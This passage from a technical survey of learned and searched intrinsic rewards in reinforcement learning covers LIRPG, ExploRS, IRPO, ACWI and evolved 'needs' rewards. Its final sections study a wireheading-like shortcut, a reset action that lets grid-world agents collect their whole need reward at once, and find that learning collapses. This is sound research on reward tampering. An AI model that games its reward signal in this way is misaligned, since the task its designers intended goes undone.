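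The comparison gives LIRPG an advantage. Zheng's group searched six values of λ and four of another setting for each game and reported the best results, but left A2C at its default settings and tuned the survival bonus on only two games. They also chose games in which A2C was already known to do well, so the results are little evidence of how LIRPG would do on games like Montezuma's Revenge.

The tests on simulated robots were fairer, because LIRPG used the same settings for all of them while the survival bonus was tuned to each robot. The robots had to move forward, and the environment accumulated their task reward and delivered it only every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The baseline was PPO. The table summarises the learning curves for a delay of 20 steps, with 10 runs of a million steps each. In the last column, the policy learned from the intrinsic reward alone, and task reward was used only to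 train that intrinsic reward.

| Robot | LIRPG against PPO | LIRPG against survival bonus | Intrinsic reward alone against the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | better | better | worse |
| HalfCheetah | better | about equal | better |
| Walker2d | better | better | similar |
| Humanoid | better | better | similar |
| Ant | worse | better | similar |

The last column is the most interesting result. A survival bonus alone gives a robot no reason to move forward, but the robots learned complex movements from the learned reward alone, so that reward must have contained much of the information in the task reward. The results are from 2018, and the baselines are old. Zheng's group could not explain the failure on Ant and wrote that understanding when the method helps would take more work.

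### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

LIRPG learns one reward for one agent on one task, and each reward update uses only the task return within an episode. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) keeps the meta-gradient but returns to the original optimal reward problem, with many agents and many environments.

Each lifetime starts with an untrained policy and a new task, and lasts for hundreds of episodes. The policy learns only from the intrinsic reward. Unlike LIRPG's, the reward network has a memory of the agent's entire lifetime so far, so it can give a different reward for a place the agent has already searched, even in an earlier episode. Another difference is that the program trains the reward to increase the task reward collected over the whole lifetime. Calculating the exact gradient for this would require working back through thousands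 of policy updates, so the program works back through only a few and uses a second network to estimate the task reward still to come.

In a set of empty rooms, the goal was invisible and stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward led agents to unvisited places until they found the goal, and then back to it in every later episode. A count bonus also leads an agent to new places, but keeps doing so after the agent has found the goal. Agents with the learned reward did better, partly because earlier lifetimes had shown that there was only one goal.

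A second task had three objects. In each lifetime, A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C in separate episodes, avoid B, and then return to whichever of A and C had been worth more. Trying A may lower the return of that episode, so training the reward on episode returns makes it discourage trying A, even though the information gained makes up for the loss over a lifetime. Agents did worse on this task and two others when Zheng and colleagues trained the reward on episode returns instead of lifetime returns, and they did worse on all four tasks without the memory of earlier episodes.

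In a task where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative for the agent's usual choice a few episodes before the swap. The policy became less fixed, and the agent adapted faster after the swap.

Zheng's group also compared the reward with RL², a method that transfers a trained policy instead. RL² did better on the original tasks because its agents already knew how to move around. But when the researchers swapped the left and right actions, and the up and down actions, the transferred policy did badly. New agents could still learn from the reward, because it depends on where an agent goes, not on which action it takes. The reward also worked for agents with extra diagonal moves and for Q-learning agents, though it had been trained on a different type of agent.

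All of these experiments used small grid worlds, and the method needs someone to supply many related tasks. As with Motif, the reward's parameters are fixed before a new agent's lifetime begins, although the reward's values depend on what that agent has done.

### Where the gradient is zero

LIRPG works poorly with very sparse rewards because step 2 multiplies the update to η by the task return. Until the agent receives some task reward, η stays at its random starting values, and the policy learns from the reward they produce. PGRD has the same problem because it multiplies its update by the task reward just received. ExploRS, covered in the next section, adds an exploration bonus for this reason and also simplifies the reward update.

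The chain rule also requires a policy that changes smoothly with the reward. A Q-learning agent that always takes its highest-rated action usually chooses the same action after a tiny change in reward, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. LIRPG therefore needs policy gradients, unlike evolutionary search, which only compares the final scores of candidate rewards. The Q-learning agents in the 2019 experiments could use a learned reward only because that reward had been trained on agents that learned by policy gradient.

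Another weakness of LIRPG is that it looks only one policy update ahead. Suppose a bonus for entering a side room would lead the agent to a key, but only after 200 updates. The first update does not improve the task return, so the meta-gradient does not favor adding the bonus. The lifetime method looks further ahead, but beyond the next few updates it depends on an accurate estimate of future task reward.

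### IRPO: changing the starting policy instead

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, use the same chain rule to compute a gradient that changes the policy from which the agent starts exploring. In their method, IRPO, the intrinsic rewards are fixed in advance.

They first show that an ordinary policy gradient is small when reward is rare. If at most a fraction ε of steps earn a reward, and no reward exceeds R_max, the gradient is at most εR_maxκ/(1 − γ), where κ limits how strongly the log probabilities respond to the parameters. With one rewarded step in a million, a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.0001κ.

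IRPO therefore makes several copies of the current policy, called the base policy, and gives each copy its own intrinsic reward. In the experiments, these rewards encourage the copies to spread out in different directions. Each copy goes through five learning updates on its own reward, and IRPO then measures how much task reward the copy collects. The gradient of that task reward passes back through all five updates to the base policy, with more weight given to copies that collected more task reward.

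A small example from Cho and Tran shows what the base policy learns. Each policy is a point on a plane. The task return is highest at (0, 0), and the one intrinsic reward is highest at (0, −2). With a step size of 0.1, each update moves a copy of the base policy a fifth of the way towards (0, −2). The best base policy is at about (0, 4.1), because five updates from there end at (0, 0). The base policy itself is poor at the task. IRPO's final output is the copy after those five updates.

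Cho and Tran tested IRPO in nine environments with sparse rewards, including mazes for a moving point and a simulated ant, and a robot arm reaching for a target. They compared it with methods including PPO, Yang's version of random network distillation, and a two-level agent that used the same intrinsic rewards as IRPO. Over 10 runs each, IRPO had the best final performance in seven environments and roughly tied for the best in the other two. On the robot arm, the distillation method and the two-level agent failed completely. Simpler methods such as PPO often learned in fewer steps, including in the ant mazes, but their final results got worse as the mazes became harder.

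With two updates per copy, the copies didn't explore enough, and with ten, learning took longer without a better result. Cho and Tran also tried to remove IRPO's bias by switching to the true policy gradient once the agent had started to find rewards, but every version of the switch lowered the final performance. When they replaced the intrinsic rewards with the outputs of a random network, IRPO did worse in one maze and about as well in another.

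IRPO looks five updates ahead, compared with one for LIRPG, but it cannot improve its intrinsic rewards, and its gradient is also zero until at least one copy reaches the task reward. It works on tasks with sparse rewards because the copies spread out well. Most of the test environments were navigation tasks, and Cho and Tran leave other tasks, such as object manipulation, for future work.

### Learning the whole rule

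LIRPG learns a reward and feeds it into a policy update that people wrote. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* proposed that a program learn the update too, including what the agent should predict, which in most algorithms is the value function.

Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, made the idea work at scale. Several of them, including Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh, had also worked on learned rewards. Their system, DiscoRL, trains a population of agents in many environments and adjusts the rule the agents use to update their policies and predictions. The resulting rule outperformed all existing rules on the standard Atari benchmark, which no learned reward in this section came close to doing. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that a later version, Disco103, matched or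 beat human-designed methods on Atari and on the game benchmarks Procgen and Crafter. It also examines how well such a rule works when the agent has a teammate that is also learning, a situation that did not occur during the rule's discovery.

According to *GREMLIN* (2026), discovering the first DiscoRL rule took about 600 million steps in each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in total. LIRPG used 50 million steps per game, and those steps also trained the agent. Others can reuse the finished DiscoRL rule without repeating the discovery, but it replaces the agent's learning algorithm. A learned reward doesn't, which is why Zheng's group could train a reward on one kind of agent and give it to another.

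## Combining a learned reward with an exploration bonus: ExploRS

LIRPG tunes a reward by tracing its effect through the agent's learning step. *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Memarian, Goo and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simpler way to learn a reward, called SORS. It trains a neural network to give every step a reward, so that ranking the agent's past episodes by total learned reward gives the same order as ranking them by task return. The policy learns from these rewards instead of the task reward.

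### Ranking past episodes

SORS compares episodes two at a time, with the same kind of loss as Motif's reward model. If episode *i* had a higher task return than episode *j*, the loss for the pair is

−log [e^L(i) / (e^L(i) + e^L(j))],

where L(i) is the discounted sum of the learned rewards in episode *i*. Motif gets its comparisons from a language model, but SORS gets them from the task return, so it needs no information that an ordinary agent would lack.

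If episode A had a higher task return than episode B, training raises the rewards of the steps in A and lowers those of the steps in B. If the same step occurs at the same point in both episodes, the two changes cancel. Over many pairs, the steps that occur mainly in good episodes get high rewards, which is a form of credit assignment.

Memarian and colleagues prove that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the task reward if both rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order and the environment has no randomness. Without randomness, each action can be judged by the best sequence it can lead to, so the action whose sequence ranks highest is best under both rewards.

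When outcomes are random, a learned reward can rank them in the right order and still make the wrong action look better. Suppose one action always earns 4, while another earns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The second action is better for the task, since it earns 5 on average. A learned reward that raised the 4 to 9 and left the 10 and 0 unchanged would keep the outcomes in order, but the first action would then be worth 9 and the second still only 5.

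Memarian and colleagues acknowledge that SORS does not strictly meet the conditions in practice. The network is trained only on episodes the agent has played, and it reproduces their order only approximately. Using the learned reward as a potential for shaping would have left the optimal policies unchanged, but the researchers decided against it because potential-based shaping acts like a change in the agent's starting values, and its effect can wear off as the agent learns.

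Memarian's group tested SORS on six simulated robots learning to move. The environment added up the task reward and gave it to the agent every 20 steps. They used SAC as the learning algorithm and ran each method five times per robot, for a million steps each time. SORS learned faster than SAC with the delayed reward in all six tasks. In every task except HalfCheetah, it did about as well as SAC with the normal reward at every step, and in Swimmer it ended with a better policy. They did not compare SORS with other ways of learning a reward, such as LIRPG.

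These tasks suit SORS because even a robot that has barely learned to move gets different returns in different episodes. If every episode scores zero, the network can't learn anything from the ranking. The agent must then find its first reward by chance, as with LIRPG.

### Three rewards in one sum

Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, in *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards* (2022), addressed this problem by adding a count bonus to a learned reward. In their method, ExploRS, the agent trains on the sum

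R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + R_φ(s, a) + B(s′),

where R is the task reward, R_φ is a learned reward with parameters φ, and B is a bonus for the state *s′* that the agent enters. The bonus is

B(s′) = λ / √((λ/B_max)² + n),

where *n* is the number of earlier visits to *s′*, or to a group of similar states. The constant under the root keeps the bonus from exceeding B_max.

The exploration bonus leads the agent to new states before it has found any task reward. Once the agent has found some, the learned reward can direct it back to the states where it did, while a bonus alone would keep sending it to the states it has visited least.

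### An update that works for any learner

The search for φ is an optimisation problem with two levels. The outer level looks for the φ that gives the highest task return J after the agent's next learning step, and the inner level describes that step:

maximise J(θ′, R) over φ, where θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J(θ, R̂).

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and α for the learning rate. LIRPG solves the same kind of problem, but its solution requires the gradient of the policy, which a Q-learning agent does not have. Devidze's group therefore replaced the agent in the inner level with a simple stand-in and worked out the answer for that:

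1. The stand-in keeps one number θ(s, a) for every action in every state, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^θ(s, a).
2. Its learning step changes θ(s, a) in proportion to the action's advantage under R̂. The advantage is the action's value minus the average value of the policy's actions in that state.
3. The task return responds to each θ(s, a) in proportion to the same action's advantage under the task reward R.
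4. By the chain rule, the effect of φ on the task return is the product of these two. For each action, the program multiplies the task advantage by the gradient of the designed advantage with respect to φ. The gradient of the policy has dropped out.
5. If the stand-in considers only immediate rewards, φ affects the designed advantage only through R_φ(s, a) minus the policy's average R_φ in that state.

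The derivation also measures the task gradient at the old policy instead of the updated one, assuming that a single step changes it little. The resulting rule is

φ ← φ + η × Σ π(a|s) × [G − V(s)] × ∇_φ [R_φ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) R_φ(s, b)],

where the first sum covers the steps of recent episodes and η is a learning rate. G is the task return from that step onwards, and V(s) is a running estimate of the usual task return from that state. In words, the update raises the learned reward of actions that did better than average on the task and lowers it for actions that did worse. The program needs to know only what the agent did and how likely each action was, so any learner can use the rule.

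For example, suppose an agent chooses between left and right with equal probability. Right earns a task reward of 1 and left earns 0, so V is 0.5. If η = 1 and the agent goes right, the learned reward for right rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the learned reward for left falls by the same amount. Going left has the same effect, because its return of 0 is 0.5 below average. Until the agent first earns a task reward, G and V are both zero and neither learned reward changes, so the agent needs the count bonus to get past this stage.

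The expert-driven part of Devidze's thesis contains a very similar rule, in which a teacher with a good policy judges each action by how well the task would go if the teacher took over afterwards. ExploRS uses the agent's own current policy instead of the teacher's. An agent that has found only a small reward can therefore learn to reward itself for going back to it. A teacher who knew of a larger reward would avoid this mistake.

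### The cost of learning in a chain

Devidze and colleagues prove a theorem about a chain of cells. With their settings, the agent starts with 20 cells to its right and 40 to its left. The episode ends when the agent steps right from the rightmost cell, which earns 1, or left from the leftmost cell, which earns nothing. Ending the episode therefore takes 21 steps to the right or 41 to the left.

The theorem applies to a simplified learner and a simplified learned reward, so it does not cover the update rule above. The learner has access to the next cell and task reward for each action. It stores one value per cell, and after each step it replaces the value of the cell it just left with the reward plus the discounted value of the next cell. The learned reward is zero until the first success, and then becomes a potential-based shaping reward. The potential of each cell on the successful route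 is the discounted return from that cell.

With the bonus alone, the agent goes straight to one end, because every cell ahead is newer than the one behind. After reaching the goal, it goes to the other end, where the cells are still new. Each success carries the value of the goal back by only one cell, so the agent needs 20 rounds of 21 + 41 steps, or 1,240 in total. With both rewards, it needs at most one trip each way, or 62 steps, because after the first success the learned reward guides it along the whole route.

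The theorem gives a minimum of 2^19 (524,288) expected steps for an agent without a bonus, with or without the learned reward. This is too high for the chain as described, because the proof counts only one route of each length to the goal, and there are 20 routes with a single step back. A step left moves the agent back by one cell, not to the start, so an agent that moves at random reaches the right end before the left in 41 of 61 episodes. The table compares the published figures with a calculation that counts every route.

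| Reward | Published cost in steps | Cost when every route counts |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | at least 524,288 | about 11,700 |
| Task reward and learned reward | at least 524,288 | about 1,220 |
| Task reward and count bonus | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| All three | at most 62 | at most 62 |

Using the learned reward and the exploration bonus together is still about 20 times as fast as using either alone, which still supports combining them. But random wandering does not take exponentially long here, and the learned reward alone does about as well as the bonus alone. The exponential bound would hold in a chain where every step left returned the agent to the start.

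### Chain, Room and LineK

The experiments used three environments, each with and without a distractor. In all of them, the agent could collect the reward at the goal repeatedly until time ran out.

| Environment | What earns 1 | What earns 0.01 with the distractor | Steps per episode | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | stepping right in the last cell, 20 cells to the right of the start | stepping left in a cell 15 cells to the left of the start | 40 | 20 |
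| Room | stepping right in the top-right corner of a grid with four rooms | stepping up in a cell of the bottom-left room | 30 | 20 |
| LineK | moving right at the goal while holding the correct key | doing so without the correct key | 60 | 30 |

The short episodes make the goal harder to find than in the theorem. With 40 steps per episode, a random walk reaches a cell 20 steps away in only about one episode in 700. The distractor in Chain is closer but gives far less reward. An agent that steps back and forth there collects about 0.13 per episode, while one that goes straight to the goal can collect about 20.

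In LineK, the agent moves along a line with the keys at one end and the goal at the other. Nine of the ten keys are wrong, and an agent that picks up a wrong key can't exchange it. If the distractor is present, the agent can go directly to the goal and collect 0.01 at a time, but it earns more only if it first goes the other way to fetch the correct key.

Devidze's group compared six techniques: the task reward alone, modified versions of SORS and LIRPG, the count bonus alone, the learned reward alone, and the full ExploRS sum. Their version of SORS kept the task reward in the sum, and their version of LIRPG used ExploRS's update, with a stand-in that had a long lookahead, instead of the original meta-gradient. The learner was REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a table in Chain and Room and a neural network in LineK. In Chain, the group also tested Q-learning with every technique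 except LIRPG.

ExploRS did better than the other five techniques in all three environments, with and without the distractor, and with both learners in Chain. The learned rewards without a bonus did poorly when there was a distractor. In Chain, all three of them could fail or lead the agent to an inferior policy. In LineK, they did worse than the task reward alone.

Devidze and colleagues explain that the distractor creates a local optimum and that a learned reward can pull the agent further into it. If the agent has collected only the distractor's rewards of 0.01, the actions that led to them did better than average, so their learned reward rises. In LineK, the learned reward could reach 0.1 per step, ten times the distractor's own reward.

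The bonus makes the agent more likely to find the goal as well. The task return for reaching the goal is several points, far above the average of a few hundredths, so it changes the learned reward much more than the distractor did. SORS would record only that the episode with the goal was better, not by how much.

The experiments also show that a changing reward must be handled carefully. The program updated the policy every two episodes but the learned reward only every five, or every 20 in LineK. In LineK, it also withheld the learned rewards from the agent for the first 5,000 episodes, because an untrained network produces arbitrary rewards. For the Q-learning agent, it limited the learned reward to between −0.01 and 0.01.

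Devidze and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are simple and that nobody has analysed how fast ExploRS converges or how stable it is. They also call for a more principled way of combining the learned reward with the bonus than adding them. ExploRS does not guarantee policy invariance, because its count bonus is not potential-based, and neither is its learned reward outside the theorem. The policies did well on the task reward in the tests, but the goal's reward was 100 times the distractor's, so a modest error in the reward would rarely have changed which policy was best.

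### Giving the bonus a different weight in each state

A fixed sum gives the bonus the same weight everywhere, even if exploring from one state often leads to task reward and exploring from another never does. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, let the weight depend on the state. According to them, earlier methods either adjusted one weight for all states or switched between several kinds of bonus during training. Their method, ACWI, uses the reward

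R + α × β(s) × I,

where I is the prediction-error bonus from Pathak's curiosity module, α is a fixed number, and β(s) is the output of a small neural network, limited to between 0.1 and 2. Before applying the weight, the program standardises the errors in each batch and sets those below the average to zero.

The network learns weights β(s) that make the weighted bonus β(s) × I correlate with the task return that follows. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 1 both next to a key and in an empty corner, but later earns an average of 0.8 after being next to the key and nothing after being in the corner. Raising the weight to 2 near the key and lowering it to 0.1 in the corner makes the weighted bonus higher where the later return is higher. A small penalty limits how far the weights move from 1. ACWI needs less computation than a meta-gradient because it doesn't have to calculate how the reward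 will change the policy.

However, a high return after a bonus doesn't show that the bonus helped, because a state next to the goal has a high later return even when the agent no longer needs to explore there. Even so, the weights fell towards 0.1 by the end of training in two of the test tasks. Nguyen and Nguyen interpret this as a shift from exploring to using what the agent had learned.

Nguyen and Nguyen compared ACWI with PPO alone and with PPO plus a bonus at five fixed weights, on five small grid tasks with five runs of each method. In four tasks, where the agent had to find keys or open doors, ACWI learned faster at first and varied less between runs. A fixed weight could do about as well in a given task, but the best one differed from task to task. They conclude that ACWI mainly makes learning faster and more stable, rather than raising the final score.

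ACWI had no clear advantage in the fifth task, a large empty room with a goal. While nearly all returns are zero, changing the weights can't improve the correlation, and the penalty keeps the weights near 1. ACWI then works like an ordinary bonus with a fixed weight, which was enough for the agent to learn the task. It therefore handles the lack of reward better than SORS or LIRPG, whose agents have no bonus to explore with.

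### Learned rewards in football

In *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration*, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) tried ExploRS's learned reward on a much larger problem, simulated football with 11 players on each side. They started from TiZero, which had originally taken about 40 days to train on hundreds of processors, and hoped better exploration would shorten the training. They added the learned reward, averaged over the players, to one version and an RND bonus to another, but didn't include ExploRS's count bonus in either.

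The teams first had to pass ten practice scenarios of increasing difficulty, winning 55% of games in the first and up to 75% in later ones. They then played full matches in phases against earlier copies of themselves. Each version had five runs of about a week.

The version with the learned reward passed eight scenarios but none of the later phases. It took 1.8 hours per scenario, about half as long as Baghi's group's own implementation of TiZero, which passed 7.6 scenarios on average. The RND version passed all ten scenarios and some of the later phases, and the group reported that it was 18.8% more efficient than TiZero.

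A revised version of the paper reports different results for plain TiZero, which also passed all ten scenarios and one later phase. By these figures, adding RND gave no clear advantage in the number of stages passed, and adding the learned reward gave worse results than plain TiZero.

The behaviour of the trained teams was also one-sided. In matches of 3,000 steps against an opponent built into the game, the team with the learned reward had the ball for 1,009 steps on average, compared with 631 for plain TiZero. It made only about five passes per match, while TiZero made 28, and it scored no goals. (The other teams were hardly better at scoring in the first version of the paper, with one goal in about 50 matches.)

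Baghi and colleagues suggest that the team came to rely too heavily on simple strategies, such as running into the goal with the ball, which work in the early scenarios and fail in the later ones. ExploRS's update could be expected to cause this, since it raises the reward of whatever has done better than average so far. TiZero's task reward also included 0.0001 for every step in possession, which may have acted as a distractor. That can't explain why the team passed so rarely, though, because the reward for a successful pass was 500 times as large. The team also lacked the count bonus, the part of ExploRS that had kept agents from settling for a distractor in Chain and LineK.

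## A searched reward and the reset action that broke it

LIRPG and ExploRS adjust one reward in small steps while an agent learns from it. A search, as in the optimal reward problem, instead trains a new agent on each of many complete rewards and keeps the best reward. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) repeatedly altered and recombined the best reward programs found so far, and agents learned better from the results than from the task reward. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010), an evolved reward also beat the best one that Singh's group had found by exhaustive search in the grid with hunger and thirst. Some newer searches use language models to write the candidate rewards. Eureka does this, and so does *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), which evolves a varied population of rewards.

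A search can evaluate a reward only by what agents do in the search environments. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested a searched reward with two things the search had not included, a new task and an action that satisfies the reward without helping with the task.

### Four needs

In Metoyer's rewards, the agent has four needs, and a different event relieves each one: seeing a view that is new in this episode, picking up an object, dropping an object, and toggling a door or box (for example, opening it). Each need is a number *h* between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5. At every step, it grows by its refill rate, and if the event happens, it falls by an amount called its relief. The program squares the four needs, multiplies each square by a weight *w*, and adds up the results:

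V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄².

The self-generated reward for a step is V before the step minus V after it, and the agent trains on this reward plus the task reward. The table shows the reward that the evolutionary search found.

| Event | Weight | Relief | Refill per step | Reward for taking the need from 0.5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.554 | 0.928 | 0.0039 | 0.14 |
| Pickup | 0.632 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.16 |
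| Drop | 0.966 | 0.564 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Toggle | 0.406 | 0.690 | 0 | 0.10 |

The first pickup takes that need from 0.5 to 0 and earns 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. The need never grows back, so later pickups in the same episode earn nothing. Drops and toggles work the same way. Only the need for new views grows back, and the agent loses a little reward at each step while it does.

The total over an episode has a ceiling, because the sum collapses as it does in potential-based shaping:

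(V₀ − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂) + … + (V_{T−1} − V_T) = V₀ − V_T.

All four weights are positive, so V_T can't be negative and the total reward can't exceed V₀, which is 0.64. Discounting doesn't raise this limit. The agent can't exceed it by repeating a loop either, because a need it has relieved must grow again, which lowers the total, before relieving it can earn more reward. The formula doesn't guarantee policy invariance, because it omits the discount factor that potential-based shaping requires.

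### Searching over twelve numbers

Each candidate reward has twelve numbers: a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each need. If a weight is negative, relieving that need lowers the reward. Metoyer compared two ways of choosing the numbers, CMA-ES and random search. CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm, draws candidates from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards those that scored best. It ran for 12 generations of 10 candidates. The random search drew 120 candidates without using the scores of earlier ones.

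To score a candidate, Metoyer trained new PPO agents on two small grid worlds, three times on each. One was DoorKey, which Forbes's group had used to test PBIM and which has a key, a door and a goal. The other was UnlockPickup, in which the agent must pick up an object behind a locked door. The score was the area under the learning curve, which is the agent's average success rate over all of training. A candidate therefore scores higher if its agents reach the same success rate earlier.

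The 240 candidates took 1,440 training runs. Metoyer then retrained the top three from each search ten times per task, which took another 120 runs, and kept the best one from each search. The protocol, including the later tests and predictions, was public on 28 October 2026, before there were any search results.

The retraining showed how noisy the first scores were. All three evolved finalists had scored higher than all three random ones, but the order reversed on the new runs. The score of the evolved reward that Metoyer kept fell from 0.692 to 0.596, while the random one's rose from 0.610 to 0.632. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour lucky candidates, which could explain the fall but not the rise. The new random seeds may also have made the tasks easier or harder.

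A search that scores each candidate on a single run is at greater risk. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba, 2026) used four evolutionary algorithms to search for schedules that change the weights of three intrinsic rewards during training. On a task with a key and a corridor, agents trained with two of the four resulting schedules got a return of zero in seven of ten runs, while agents trained on the task reward alone did well on average.

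### A task the search never used

For the final comparison, Metoyer trained 20 new agents per reward on the two training tasks and on KeyCorridorS3R2, which neither search had used. There, the agent must open a side room to get a key, then unlock another door to reach a ball. The table gives the mean area and, in brackets, the number of runs that solved the task. A run solved the task if its success rate averaged at least 90% at the end of training.

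| Reward added to the task reward | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 (0) | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) |
| Episodic novelty bonus | 0.064 (0) | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) |
| Best of random search | 0.298 (0) | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) |
| Best of evolutionary search | 0.457 (4) | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 (20) | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) |

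On the held-out task, the evolved reward beat the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the random-search reward, as Metoyer had predicted. Only four of its 20 runs solved the task, and most of its agents learned it only partly. On the two training tasks, the tests showed no advantage for the evolved reward over the random-search reward. Each search contributed only one reward to this comparison, so the results can't show which search method is better.

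Random search may have done well because only a few choices mattered. Candidates tended to score higher if their weights for pickups and toggles were positive and neither need refilled. A random candidate has an even chance of getting each of these four choices right, so about one in 16 gets all four right, or seven or eight in a search of 120. Metoyer noticed this pattern after the search and did not test the explanation.

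The hand-designed reward came from an earlier study by Metoyer. On the held-out task, it used extra information by counting only picking up a key and opening the door that was locked at the start. Its need for opening doors also refilled, whereas the evolved reward's toggle need is used up by the first door the agent opens, which may be the wrong one. After that, the evolved reward no longer encourages the agent to open the locked door. This is a plausible reason for the gap between 0.768 and 0.457, but it can't be confirmed because Metoyer's records don't include door events. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward counted any pickup and any toggle, it did much worse than the evolved one.

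A single held-out task is thin evidence of transfer, particularly as all three tasks involve fetching a key and unlocking a door.

### An action that empties every need

Metoyer next retrained agents with the evolved reward on DoorKey and gave them a shortcut. The game's "done" action, which normally does nothing, now set all four needs to zero before the program calculated the reward, so the agent received the whole of V at once. Taking this action on the first step earns 0.64, the most an agent can get from its needs in an entire episode.

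Metoyer had predicted that learning would collapse, and it did. The table compares 20 runs with the reset and 20 without it.

| Measure | Without reset | With reset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean area under the learning curve | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 | 4 |
| Share of steps spent on "done", last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |
| Average reward from needs per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
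| Policy entropy at the end of training | 0.387 | 1.516 |

With the reset, agents also did worse than those trained on the task reward alone, with a mean area of 0.136 against 0.286. This comparison is weaker because the two sets of runs used different random seeds and Metoyer had not planned a test for it. With 20 runs each, chance could easily produce the difference between four solved runs and eight. But in the earlier study, 20 other runs on the task reward alone reached 0.438, which is even further above 0.136.

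### Collapsed learning or a habit of tampering

Before the test, Metoyer decided to call the result "wireheading-like" if the area fell at least 0.05 below that of the task reward alone and agents typically pressed the reset more than once per episode late in training. (Wireheading commonly means an agent stimulating its own reward signal.) The result met both conditions, but Metoyer concedes the second is too easy to meet. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press the reset on 14.3% of steps, or about 91 times in a full 640-step episode.

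The trained agents pressed it less often than that. Their press rate rose above the random level early in training, then fell to 7.9% in the last tenth, so they don't seem to have learned to keep pressing. Pressing again also earns little, because after one press the needs for pickups, drops and toggles stay at zero for the rest of the episode. The need for new views grows so slowly that another press ten steps later earns less than 0.001.

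The high reward from needs doesn't show that the agent learned a habit either, because an agent acting at random would also collect almost the full 0.64. It would press the reset every seven steps on average and end most episodes with its needs close to zero.

The policy entropy, which measures how random an agent's choice of actions is, suggests a failure to learn. With seven actions, its maximum is 1.946, reached when the agent chooses completely at random. The agents with the reset averaged 1.516, about the same as choosing at random among four or five actions. That average includes the four successful runs. If those four ended with the same entropy as the agents without the reset, the other 16 averaged about 1.80, which is close to random.

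The formula explains why the reward stopped helping. An agent that still acts mostly at random will soon take the reset action, and from then on it earns nothing for picking up the key or opening the door. Losing the guidance that made the evolved reward useful should bring the agent down to the level of one with the task reward alone, but doesn't explain why it would do worse.

### The same failure with a hand-designed reward

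*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) had already reported this collapse with the hand-designed reward. That reward had three needs, for new views, grasping objects and opening doors, all of which refilled. Across four settings in DoorKey, 71 of 80 runs solved the task without a reset action and two of 80 solved it with one. In an easier version of the corridor task, all 20 runs without the reset action succeeded and none of the 20 with it did. The policies of agents with the reset action ended up close to random here too.

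The earlier study also tested whether the reset made the hand-designed reward worse than no designed reward. With PPO's usual normalisation, which rescales the learning signal within each batch, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey on the task reward alone. On the same seeds, one of 20 solved it with the hand-designed reward and the reset. When Metoyer turned normalisation off, no run in either group solved the task, so that comparison was uninformative.

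The agents did not fail because giving up the task paid better. An agent that never reaches the goal could earn at most 0.75 in total under the hand-designed reward. Metoyer checked 200 DoorKey layouts and found that in every one, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by pressing the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. Trained agents earned about 0.7. (The check assumes an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the real ones saw only a 7 × 7 area.)

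The evolved reward has the same property. In those 200 layouts, the shortest route to the goal was never more than 26 steps. An agent that presses the reset once and then takes that route earns about 0.64 from its needs and, after discounting, at least 0.74 from the task. An agent that never reaches the goal can't earn more than 0.64. The best policy might therefore press the reset, but it would still solve the task.

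Metoyer suggests that the reset interferes with learning because it gives rewards immediately and often, while an agent acting at random rarely reaches the goal. With normalisation, the many small rewards from resets set the scale for each batch and may outweigh the occasional success. The logs are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Nearly all the agents with a reset reached the goal at some point early in training, but in most of the 77 runs that later failed, the agent never learned to repeat its first success. The agent had partly learned the task before failing in only seven of those runs.

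A large enough penalty for pressing reset solved the problem. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, three of 20 runs solved DoorKey, and with 0.1 all 20 did, although the agents learned more slowly than those without the reset action. Metoyer had expected agents to keep pressing reset at 0.1.

Both studies used only PPO, with nearly the same settings throughout. One setting gives PPO a small incentive to keep its policy varied, and Metoyer did not test whether a different value would prevent the collapse. The agent could also reset at every step, which may not be possible in a real system.

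### Tampering with what the reward measures

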